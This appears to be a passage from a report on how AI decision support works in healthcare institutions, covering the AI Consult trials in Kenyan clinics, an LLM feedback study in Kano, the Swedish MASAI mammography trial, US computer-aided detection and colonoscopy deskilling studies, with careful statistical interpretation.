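No institution used the tree in this research. The people whose answers served as second opinions had judged the case without knowing that it was in dispute. In a clinic, a doctor asked to break a tie would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might judge differently even without seeing their answers. The first doctor might also take less care, knowing that the AI would check the answer.

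Whether the tree requires more judgments or fewer depends on what the institution does now. Averaged over the ten datasets, it needs about 34 extra judgments per 100 cases and avoids four or five errors, or roughly eight extra judgments for each error avoided. But a programme that already has two people judge every case, as some breast screening programmes do, could need fewer judgments with the tree than it does now.

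The second person's accuracy also matters. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, the least accurate third did 17 points better in the tree than with advice if the second person was among the most accurate third, but about a point worse if the second person was also among the least accurate third. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and ask senior doctors only about disputed cases.

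Unlike ordinary advice, the tree leaves a record in every case of what a person and the AI each decided alone. An institution that learns the true outcomes can therefore keep tracking both and see whether their errors are becoming more alike.

The tree allows no discussion, so a person who sees why the AI is wrong can't explain it to the others. Chiang and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that, in earlier research, some groups did better than their best member and others did worse than their members could have done alone. Since the reanalysis combined separate answers, it could not measure what discussion would have added. An institution could collect separate judgments first and hold a discussion only where they conflict, but *Beyond AI advice* did not test that version.

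The tree also works only if there are two possible answers. If a doctor has to name a disease, the first person, the AI and the second person may give three different diagnoses. A 2025 study by Zöller, Berger and colleagues examined diagnosis from clinical vignettes (written descriptions of patients), and its title states the main result: *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. Berger and colleagues, who share an author with that study, group it with other work that combines independent human and AI judgments, typically with an algorithm that learns how much weight to give each.

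Such weights could let an institution rely more on the AI for one kind of case and more on its doctors for another. Unlike the tree, however, they require past cases with known answers. A vignette also gives everyone the same finished description, while in a clinic someone first has to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order.

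## Primary-care clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training plus a supervised internship and often has no doctor to consult. Two large studies have tested an AI tool in these clinics. In the first, physicians found fewer errors in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The second followed patients for two weeks and found no clear difference in how they fared with or without the tool.

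### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult. In an early version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The version in both studies runs in the background. When a clinician fills in a key part of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medication, and moves on, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model also receives a summary of the relevant clinical guidelines, and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

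Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore. Red means a danger to the patient and opens a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing but does not have to change anything.

In an example from Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

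### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits and rated each part from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits and one treatment error per 13.9. These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%.

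The tool had little effect on treatment errors in the first month (a reduction of 4%, interval −3% to 11%). Managers found that clinicians often did not act on red alerts, which some may not have seen or read. In 35–40% of visits, at least one part of the record was still red at the end, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing clinicians its alerts. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others. The benefit therefore came from both the tool and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it, and a clinic that only installed the software might see much less.

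The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. For visits that two of them rated, agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it can't explain the result. A shared preference for detailed notes could explain it, since by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

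Penda also called patients eight days after their visit, but only about 38% answered. Of those who had seen a clinician with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The trial of patient outcomes

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. All of an officer's patients belong to the same arm, so the trial is cluster-randomised.

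The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients' clinicians had used the tool. Only about 1% of patients were lost to follow-up, far fewer than in the first study.

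Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and found them clearly better with the tool. The odds of a higher rating with the tool were 1.74 times the odds without it for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. All three intervals were well above 1.

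### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The odds of failure are the number of patients who had a failure divided by the number who did not. For rare events, an odds ratio of 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures. But the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, which gives an odds ratio of 1.08. In news coverage, the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease.

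The two results can differ because the arms had different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI arm, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

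| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 15 of 3,000 (0.5%) | 8 of 2,000 (0.4%) |
| High-risk clinic | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) | 104 of 5,000 (2.1%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because more of the patients treated with it come from the high-risk clinic. Comparing results within each clinic avoids this problem, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

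The trial's statistical model made such a comparison by allowing each clinic and each officer a separate underlying failure rate. The estimated effect favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. The agreement between clinics is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Differences between officers may also explain part of the gap between the raw and adjusted results, since a few busy officers with many failures can change a raw rate considerably.

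The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but neither result shows that the tool helped or harmed patients. A rough calculation that does not account for clinics or officers gives the raw odds ratio an interval of 0.81 to 1.43, which overlaps widely with the adjusted ratio's interval.

### What a 2% failure rate does to a trial

Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect. If the true odds ratio was 0.77, a trial with this much uncertainty had only about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result.

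The first study gives some idea of what effect to expect. If treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and each error was equally likely to cause one, 12.7% fewer errors would mean 12.7% fewer failures, a fall from 20 to about 17.5 per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 134,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the same allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for similarities among patients of the same officer. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

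Even this calculation is optimistic, because many patients fail to recover for reasons unrelated to errors. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham's statement that many primary-care conditions get better by themselves. The physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better after eight days. Most of what the physicians counted as errors therefore had no effect that patients noticed within eight days.

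A small effect could still matter to an institution with many patients. The trial's best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the best estimate would mean about 2,000 fewer failures a year. Using the model cost about 4 cents per patient, or about $8 for each failure avoided, excluding staff time, software and training. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but the tool could still be worth its cost.

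Patients in the AI arm also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics on average, which is more than the model cost. Agweyu and colleagues did the spending analysis only after the trial, so the saving needs confirmation.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts. It rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

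The tool seems to have given mostly good advice that clinicians often did not fully use, which could have reduced its effect on patients. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. However, the panel worked from records and may not have known why a clinician ignored an alert. For example, the patient might have refused a test or already left for the pharmacy.

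Overriding the tool can also be harmful. The first study collected 12 reports of possible safety problems, including two deaths. One patient was an infant with low oxygen levels whose clinician had the tool. It had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but alerts did not appear reliably at the time, and it's unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool, though the silent version had also produced red alerts. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but 12 reports are too few to rule out rare harms.

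### Effects that a whole clinic shares

Both studies assigned the tool to individual clinicians, so colleagues with and without it worked in the same clinics. The studies can measure differences the tool causes between the two groups' patients, but not any effect that the whole clinic shares.

Some benefits may have spread to clinicians without the tool. One clinician in the first study described better notes as having a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Note lengths offer some support for this. The typical note grew during the study from about 500 to 600 characters among clinicians with the tool, and from about 400 to 490 among those without it, though other changes at Penda could also have lengthened everyone's notes. Better decisions may have spread less easily than longer notes, because the share of visits in which the first alert for some part of the record was red, or would have been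 if the clinician had the tool, fell from 45% to 35% for clinicians with the tool and did not fall for the others.

Many of the control officers had probably used AI Consult in the weeks before the trial, when half of Penda's clinicians had it. If they had learned from it to avoid common mistakes, as the fall in red alerts suggests, the control arm was already benefiting from the tool. An error in the records system also briefly gave some control officers access, which affected 45 visits.

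Agweyu and colleagues note that such spillovers would make the tool look less effective than it is. Harms shared by both groups would make it look more effective than it is. In the first study, clinicians with the tool typically spent 16.4 minutes on a visit, and those without it spent 13.0. If the longer visits lengthened the queue, patients in both groups would have waited longer, and a comparison between the groups would have missed most of the harm. This may not be a large problem, since typical consultations in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both arms. But neither study can show whether a clinic serves its patients better when everyone uses the tool than when nobody does. Testing that would require assigning whole clinics to use the tool or not, which takes many more patients.

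### Four yardsticks in Kano

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health extension workers in two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. These workers have a three-year diploma and treat many patients in places without doctors.

For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The study compares two plans for the same patient, so differences between patients or clinics can't distort the result as they did the raw rates in Kenya. Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study could not measure whether patients recovered.

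The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. Abaluck and colleagues used four yardsticks to judge whether the changes were improvements:

- The on-site physicians rated both plans without being told which was which.
- The researchers compared each plan with the physician's own plan.
- Laboratory tests showed which patients had malaria, a urinary tract infection or anaemia.
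- Academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the written plans for 59 of them.

The following table gives one result for each yardstick, and adds the on-site physicians' ratings of the 59 patients whose plans the academics reviewed.

| Measure | Before AI comments | Change in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physician found an error | 64.2% | −0.9 (1.6) |
| Plan lacked a drug the physician prescribed | 65.6% | −1.4 (0.8) |
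| Treatment did not fit the test result | 7.4% | −0.4 (0.4) |
| Academic physician found an error, 59 patients | 63.4% | −15.8 (4.4) |
| On-site physician found an error, same 59 patients | 93.2% | −3.6 (4.8) |

Only the academic reviewers saw a clear improvement. On-site physicians noticed slightly fewer missing medicines and care instructions, each down by 2 to 3 percentage points from about 40%, but more useless tests. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025) reports four primary outcomes that were named in the study plan. Three came from the on-site physicians' ratings and one from the laboratory tests, and none improved significantly at the 5% level.

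The laboratory tests show that, after the AI's comments, health workers mostly changed their testing of patients who did not have the condition being tested for. They ordered 22 fewer malaria tests for these patients, but 23 more anaemia tests and 13 more urine tests. Of the 79 positive results for the three conditions, the original plans would have caught 19 and the revised plans 20.

The on-site physicians' plans would have caught only 16 of the 79. The physicians ordered far fewer tests overall, and at least one kind of missed case, mild anaemia, may not have seemed urgent. Still, their low catch rate is a reason not to treat the physician's plan as the right answer. A health worker who ordered a useful test the physician had not thought of would have moved further from that plan.

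### What a note leaves out

A reviewer who reads only a clinician's note can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms and whether the treatment fits the diagnosis, but can't know about a symptom the clinician never asked about. Suppose a patient has had a cough for two months and has lost weight, but the health worker records only "cough" and diagnoses a cold. The note is consistent, so a reviewer may rate it well. A physician who talks to the patient may suspect tuberculosis.

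An AI that reads the same note as the reviewer may miss the same problems. It can still remove contradictions and suggest standard advice, which the reviewer can recognise as improvements. When their errors are correlated in this way, the rating overstates how much the AI has helped. This concern applies to the ratings in both Kenyan studies, since the reviewers worked from the records.

Differences in information don't fully explain the disagreement in Kano, because the academic reviewers there also saw the on-site physician's note and the test results. According to Abaluck and colleagues, the disagreement came mainly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often recommended acting on it, and the academics expected this to prevent more harm than the on-site physicians expected. The study can't establish which group was right. The academics had more training and may have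 understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the medicine.

The size of the disagreement is also uncertain. There were only 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected because the on-site physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. The academics' estimate of the fall in errors is 12 points larger than the on-site physicians', but with these standard errors, the gap could just about be due to chance. The reviewers differed more clearly on which plan would do less harm, with the academics clearly favouring the revised plan and the on-site physicians having no clear preference.

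To test how much the missing information mattered, Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the physician's description of each patient along with the health worker's plan. The AI's suggestions about drugs and tests improved somewhat. Suggestions that would bring the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient, and those that would take it further away fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Judged against the physician's plan, the AI still made almost as many suggestions that would worsen the health worker's plan as suggestions that would improve it.

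### How well health workers filtered the advice

A common argument for decision support is that users will accept good advice and reject bad advice. In Kano, the AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% of these changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Health workers followed about a third of all suggestions.

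The next table, calculated from the study's averages, shows how often they followed each kind.

| Suggestion about | Followed if it led towards the physician's plan | Followed if it led away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Care advice | 34% | 11% |
| Patient's history and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |

Overall, health workers were hardly more likely to follow a helpful suggestion than an unhelpful one. The last row gives a discrimination score (*d′*) of 0.10 on the signal detection measure that Berger and colleagues used, where zero means no ability to tell good advice from bad. For prescriptions the score is 0.43, about what the average rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets imply.

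The overall figures do not show this skill because many of the helpful suggestions were to ask the patient another question or examine them again. These suggestions could have filled gaps in the note, but health workers rarely followed them, and they were among the least followed of all. Health workers may have had little time, or found it awkward to go back to a patient they had already questioned.

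These figures depend on GPT-5, a later language model, which classified the suggestions and judged whether health workers had followed them. A suggestion counted as helpful only if it matched the physician's plan, so some of the "unhelpful" suggestions may have been good ideas that the physician missed.

The health workers viewed the AI much more favourably, reporting that it had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients and had made an error for only 0.5%. They may have under-reported errors because each report meant extra paperwork. In a final survey, 56% of them said the AI sometimes made errors. In the first Kenyan study, every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care. Such surveys can show whether people will use a tool, but the Kano results show that users can be enthusiastic about advice that barely improves their decisions.

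### Why better notes may not have led to better outcomes

One explanation for the Kenyan results is that AI Consult improved the records more than the care. Ratings of diagnoses, notes and treatment plans improved by almost the same amount, as we would expect if reviewers rated all three higher when the notes were fuller. Measures that depend less on writing did not improve. Among feverish patients, 42% received antibiotics correctly with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the relevant patients, compared with 5.5% for clinicians without it, and were no more likely to start treatment.

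But the tool did change some decisions. Physicians in the first study found fewer wrong medicines as well as fewer missing details, and the trial found lower spending on antibiotics. The samples for single conditions were also small. The antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients with fever, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Most likely, care improved somewhat, but by less than the ratings of the notes suggest.

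The outcome measures may also have missed benefits. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they wanted. If so, a tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could lead more patients to seek care elsewhere and look like a failure. The same problem may have affected the trial, which counted patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, although its panel reviewed each case.

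Two weeks is also a short time, and a longer study could find benefits that the trial missed. The infant with the heart defect might have seemed well for more than two weeks if Njeri had sent him home, and untreated high blood pressure usually does its damage over years. However, the trial gives little reason to expect a benefit for high blood pressure, because clinicians with the tool did not diagnose or treat more of it.

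Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) mention several limits of the Kano studies in a presentation with the same title as the study plan. The work took place outside the malaria season, and the health workers were better trained than average and knew that nobody would carry out their plans. The AI might have made more difference with more malaria cases or less experienced workers.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for its time. A newer model would probably give fewer poor suggestions, which could help considerably in settings like Kano, where health workers had trouble filtering them out. In Kenya, the panel already approved of 92% of the advice that came with red alerts, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. A better model would make little difference there unless it also led clinicians to follow more of the advice,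 and it would still lack any information that nobody had asked the patient for.

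## Breast screening programmes

The Kenyan trial was too small to detect a realistic effect on patients' recovery. Breast screening programmes examine far more people, and they have an established way of counting the cancers they miss. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, researchers compared screening with and without AI, and screening with AI did better on most measures.

### Double reading and the cancers it misses

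A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who usually has no symptoms. In double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists discuss any mammogram that either reader flags and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. The second reader there can see the first reader's decision, so the two judgments are not fully independent. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, a 2008 trial report, cites studies in which a second reader raised the number of cancers found by 4% to 14%, and describes double reading as standard in at least 12 European countries.

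A screening programme soon learns which of its recalls were false alarms, because the women it recalls have further tests. It can't immediately tell which cancers it missed, because the other women don't have a biopsy. This resembles the problem of selective labels in courts, but in screening, time partly solves it, because many of the missed cancers grow and cause symptoms before the next appointment. Doctors call these interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines them as breast cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

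The interval cancer rate measures the whole programme, because it counts a missed cancer whether the fault lay with a reader, the software or the consensus discussion. It also counts tumours that were not yet visible at screening. To separate these from missed cancers, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and classify each as a true negative, minimal signs or a false negative. This step is unnecessary in a randomised trial, because fast-growing tumours should be about equally common in both arms.

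### How the Swedish trial used AI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer…*).

In the AI arm, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start but could not see the software's marks on suspicious areas until the end of the reading. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of this group, so they did not simply follow the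 software.

Showing the score first was deliberate. The researchers wanted radiologists to be more alert when cancer was likely and slower to raise a false alarm when it was not. (Other trials keep the judgments separate. In one that *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, the AI was a third reader whose results the radiologists could not see.)

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
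|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, where known cancers include both those found at screening and interval cancers. The difference in sensitivity between the arms was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall, was 98.5% in both arms.

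The number of readings fell by 44%, both in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women and in the full trial. Most of this reduction follows from the design, since giving more than 90% of mammograms to a single reader removes nearly half the readings however good the software is. The trial had to establish whether the programme could drop those readings without missing more cancers. The figure is also a count of readings, not hours, so it doesn't show whether a reading takes longer when the reader has a score and marks to consider.

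### The non-inferiority test

When an ordinary statistical test finds no significant difference between two methods, that does not show they are equally good, because a small trial will often miss a difference even when one method is much worse. MASAI therefore used a non-inferiority test, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method can be and still be acceptable. They accept the new method only if the whole confidence interval excludes results worse than that limit.

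The limit in MASAI was an interval cancer rate 20% higher than with double reading, or a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading passed narrowly, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%.

The ratio of 0.88 means 12% fewer interval cancers, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.41). In a programme that screens 100,000 women, the confidence interval runs from about 62 fewer interval cancers to about 32 more. A trial would need roughly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a radiologist in Barcelona, treated the reduction as an established benefit in comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women…* (2026), but the data do not establish it.

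Whether 20% is the right limit depends on what the programme gains from using the AI. A region that can't find enough radiologists may reasonably accept some risk of extra interval cancers if the AI lets it screen everyone on time. A region with plenty of radiologists could ask for a stricter limit, or use the AI and keep the second reader.

### What the extra cancers mean

The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. That makes 420 known cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given both arms about the same number of women with cancer, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 65.

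Double reading would probably have left most of the extra cancers undiscovered for at least the length of the follow-up. Some would have appeared at the next screening round, so the AI found them earlier, which may make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, because the woman has treatment she did not need.

A programme can improve its sensitivity without missing fewer of the cancers that later cause symptoms. If AI had found the 76 extra cancers without preventing a single interval cancer, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, about two thirds of the observed increase, but the interval cancer rate would not have changed.

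Hernström and colleagues give reasons to think that many of the extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which had not spread, and there was no increase in the low-grade kind that is most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next screening round should help to settle the question, because if AI mostly found cancers early, fewer should turn up in that round among the women who had AI-supported screening.

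The trial can't show whether fewer women die of breast cancer, since deaths are rarer than interval cancers and often come many years later. Kristina Lång, its senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is a very good surrogate for breast cancer mortality. That may be true, but MASAI did not clearly reduce that rate. The trial supports a narrower claim that is still useful to an institution, which is that this programme found more cancers with little more than half the readings and no more false alarms, and that its interval cancer rate was probably not much worse and may have been better.

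### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Software had been much less successful in breast screening before MASAI. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, based largely on reader studies, which test performance on a prepared set of mammograms. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers, began paying extra for it in 2002. By the time *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) appeared, US clinics used CAD for most screening mammograms, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

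Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first of two large studies of CAD in practice, published in 2007. It covered 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during that period. At those seven, according to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The share of women with a suspicious mammogram who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the rate of cancer detection did not change.

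Lehman and colleagues' study was larger and covered digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity, specificity and the detection of invasive cancer did not differ between the two groups. Radiologists found more in situ cancers with CAD, which may mean that CAD added to overdiagnosis.

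Neither study assigned CAD at random, so facilities or radiologists with CAD may have differed in other ways. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study with a contrary result, in which CAD increased a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. But both large studies found that routine use brought little or no benefit, and Fenton's suggests that it did harm.

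One likely reason is the number of false marks. Very few of the women screened have cancer, so most of the marks are false, as with flags for any rare disease. Radiologists who take the marks seriously will recall more healthy women, as at the facilities in Fenton's study, while those who learn to dismiss them will work much as before, which would fit Lehman's results. A reader study can hide this problem because its prepared set usually contains a much higher proportion of cancers than real screening does, so a larger share of the marks are correct.

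Radiologists may also search less carefully when they expect the software to catch what they miss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which mammogram readers found fewer cancers when they expected such support.

MASAI's software was more capable than routine CAD, and it gave each mammogram an overall score, which could reassure a radiologist as well as raise suspicion. The programme also changed how readings were assigned, while US clinics mostly added marks to a single radiologist's reading. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show which of them made the difference. A hospital that buys the same software but uses only its marks should not expect the same results.

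### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens to doctors' unaided work after AI is introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is widely used to measure quality because patients of doctors with higher rates later have fewer cancers.

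In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, as part of a trial in which it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months or so before the software was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures with the new system at each centre. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

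| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |
| After its introduction, all | 1,382 | 24.0% |

On days without AI, the rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was still lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

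The last two rows show why this matters for measuring an institution. A researcher who arrived after the AI was introduced and compared days with and without it would have credited it with a gain of 2.9 points. Yet the centres as a whole found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit, if doctors in the control groups had become less skilled from using AI at other times.

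The same concern applies in principle to MASAI, where radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which arm they would read. The results show no clear sign of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that double reading found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 per 1,000 in the full trial. But these figures would not reveal a decline in the first weeks.

### Objections and later studies

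The Polish study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. But the study left out screening colonoscopies, and the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients with other reasons for a colonoscopy. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less, which weakens the objection.

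But the suspension raises a different problem, because the additional patients came from waiting lists and may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. The fall was also largest at the two centres where rates had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, were as common after the introduction as before.

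Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits, for example by waiting for the software's marks instead of searching the whole image. A change of habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined without AI would be no better off. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the work as hypothesis-generating.

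Later evidence has mostly not confirmed the fall. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed each doctor before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

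| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but did not clearly keep the gain afterwards. Their polyp detection rate looks higher at the end than at the start mainly because the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the final colonoscopies. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier results gives an odds ratio of 1.03 (interval 0.79 to 1.34).

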